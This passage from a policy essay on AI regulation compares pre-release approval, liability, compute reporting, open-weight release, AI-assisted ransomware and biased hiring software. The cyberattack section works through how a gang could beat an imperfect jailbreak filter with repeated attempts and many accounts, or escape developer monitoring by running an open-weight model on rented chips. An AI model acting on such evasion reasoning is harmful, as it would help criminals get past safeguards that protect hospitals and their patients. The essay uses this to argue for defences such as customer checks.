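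In the June episode, Commerce acted three days after Fable 5 came out, when customers had already begun to rely on it. If approval had been required before release, as under the MONITOR Act, officials and Anthropic could have argued about the jailbreak before the launch, and a delay would have disrupted fewer people. But every model would have to wait for approval, including the harmless ones. Suppose approval takes 30 days and the regulator finds a serious problem in one model out of twenty. For each problem found, developers would lose a total of 570 days of sales on the other nineteen models, so the regulator's speed matters a great deal.

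Holding developers liable for harm avoids this wait and gives them a reason to look for problems that no official has thought of. But liability does little about harms that cost more than the company is worth. A developer worth $500 billion could easily cover the damage from a hacked hospital, but only a small fraction of the damage from a pandemic.

All three proposals would need a way to find the developers they cover. Companies that sell frontier models are easy to find, but a company that trains in secret or keeps its strongest model for internal use has no product for officials to notice. Cloud reports would give the new regulator an independent list of who has used enough computing to matter. This is probably the best use of chip controls inside the United States. A government can start collecting that information abroad through export licences before any of the three proposals becomes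 law.

### Open-weight models

A developer that hosts its model can see requests, block some of them, close accounts and take the model down. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for copies that other people run, and users can remove the safeguards with a little further training. The European Commission can order a recall, but that only stops the developer from offering the weights.

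The last good opportunity to control an open-weight model is therefore before its release, when a regulator can still ask for tests. Testers would have to assume that users can remove every safeguard, and assess what the model could do without any. This is a stricter test than a hosted model needs to pass, and developers of open models will reasonably object.

The test also applies only to developers a government can reach, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, is about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, which is wider than Kimi's overall lag.

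These gaps suggest how long restricting a closed model can delay wider access to its abilities. If Mythos 5's cyber abilities were at the frontier in June 2026 and the gap is six to seven months, anyone could download a model with similar abilities by about January 2027. The average gap may not hold for every ability, and the comparison leaves out models that companies haven't released. Still, a government that restricts a hosted model should assume it has only months to prepare for an open equivalent.

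Chip rules only slightly make up for this. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. At $2 per chip-hour, renting them would cost $768 a day. Every proposal for cloud reporting would miss a customer that small by a wide margin. Sastry and colleagues think compute rules could still identify who is able to run a model on a very large scale, but this would help only if the danger comes from thousands of copies rather than one.

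Open weights also have advantages, and the June shutdown provided one of the best arguments for them. A Canadian business that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight because of a letter it could not answer. If it had been running an open-weight model on its own server, no government could have switched the model off remotely. Foreign governments will have noticed this too, and some will prefer a slightly weaker model that they can keep.

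### An AI-assisted cyberattack

If a criminal gang uses a hosted AI model to help it break into hospitals and demand a ransom, the model's developer is in the best position to stop it. In testing, Anthropic's Mythos took 31 minutes to write working attack code for a known flaw in Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic limits that model to vetted users, and OpenAI has a similar scheme for its own cyber-capable models, while everyone else gets a version with filters.

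An imperfect filter can work well if someone watches for repeated attempts. If a jailbreak succeeds 1% of the time, a gang that can try 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If each blocked attempt also carries a 5% chance that the developer closes the account, the gang's chance of success before losing the account falls to about 17%. With ten accounts it rises to 84%, so the developer also has to make it hard for one customer to open many accounts, which makes customer checks as useful here as they are for chips.

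The gang could avoid all this by running an open-weight model on 16 rented chips. No developer would see its requests, and to the cloud company it would look like an ordinary small customer. Chip rules would then help only after an attack. If investigators traced it to a particular server, the cloud company could shut that server down at once. Sastry and colleagues compare this with shutting down the servers behind illegal drug websites, whose owners are often anonymous. A much larger attack, with thousands of copies of the model searching for flaws at the same time, would need thousands of chips, and a cloud company that checked its biggest customers might notice the gang before the attack began.

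The users in this case are the criminals, and hacking is already a crime almost everywhere. But by the deterrence condition, a long prison sentence does little if the police rarely catch anyone, and many ransom gangs work from countries that won't extradite them.

Hospitals can do more against cyberattacks than the law can. If a model can turn a published flaw into an attack in half an hour, a hospital that takes 30 days to install an update is exposed for nearly all of that time. A hospital regulator could require faster updates and offline copies of patient records, which would help against every attacker, including those who don't use AI. Kapoor and colleagues want more of this kind of resilience.

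If developers initially restrict their strongest models to defenders, and open-weight models catch up six or seven months later, defenders have that head start to find and repair the flaws. If they don't make the repairs, the restriction only postpones the attacks.

### Biased hiring

Suppose an employer uses an AI model to choose which of 10,000 applicants to interview. At 1,500 tokens per application, a small model with seven billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to read them all. One H100 at 40% utilisation could do this in about nine minutes, for roughly 30 cents. If the model unfairly marks down women who have taken time off to have children, nothing about the chip's use will show it. Chip companies can't help with this, and a government that restricted their sales because of it would punish everyone else who needs chips.

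The employer has the evidence needed to check hiring software for discrimination. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job and the software selects 200 of the men and 120 of the women for interviews, women are selected at 60% of the men's rate. Guidelines that American agencies adopted in 1978 treated anything below 80% as a warning sign. The figure doesn't prove discrimination, since the two groups might differ in relevant experience, but an investigator can use it to decide where to look. Another employer might use the same model with a lower pass mark and select 200 men and 180 women, which would raise no concern. The developer wouldn't know either result unless the employers reported it.

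A developer can correct a biased model at once for every employer that uses it, which an employer can't do. If 5,000 employers use the model, an agency that inspects 1% of them each year will visit only 50. The developer can also test the model on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or sex, and tell employers what it found. That makes employers' own checks easier but doesn't replace them, because an employer can use a fair model unfairly.

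The user is the recruiter who reads the model's scores. A careless recruiter may accept every score without reading the applications, and a rule that requires human oversight won't change much if the employer allows 20 seconds for each application.

In Europe, the AI Act's duties for hiring software won't apply until December 2027. In the meantime, ordinary discrimination law covers employers, but it relies heavily on complaints, and rejected applicants seldom know that software turned them down or how it treated other applicants. As with chips, a sensible first step would be for employers to keep records of who applied, whom the software rejected and who got the job, because an agency investigating a complaint two years later can't do much without them.
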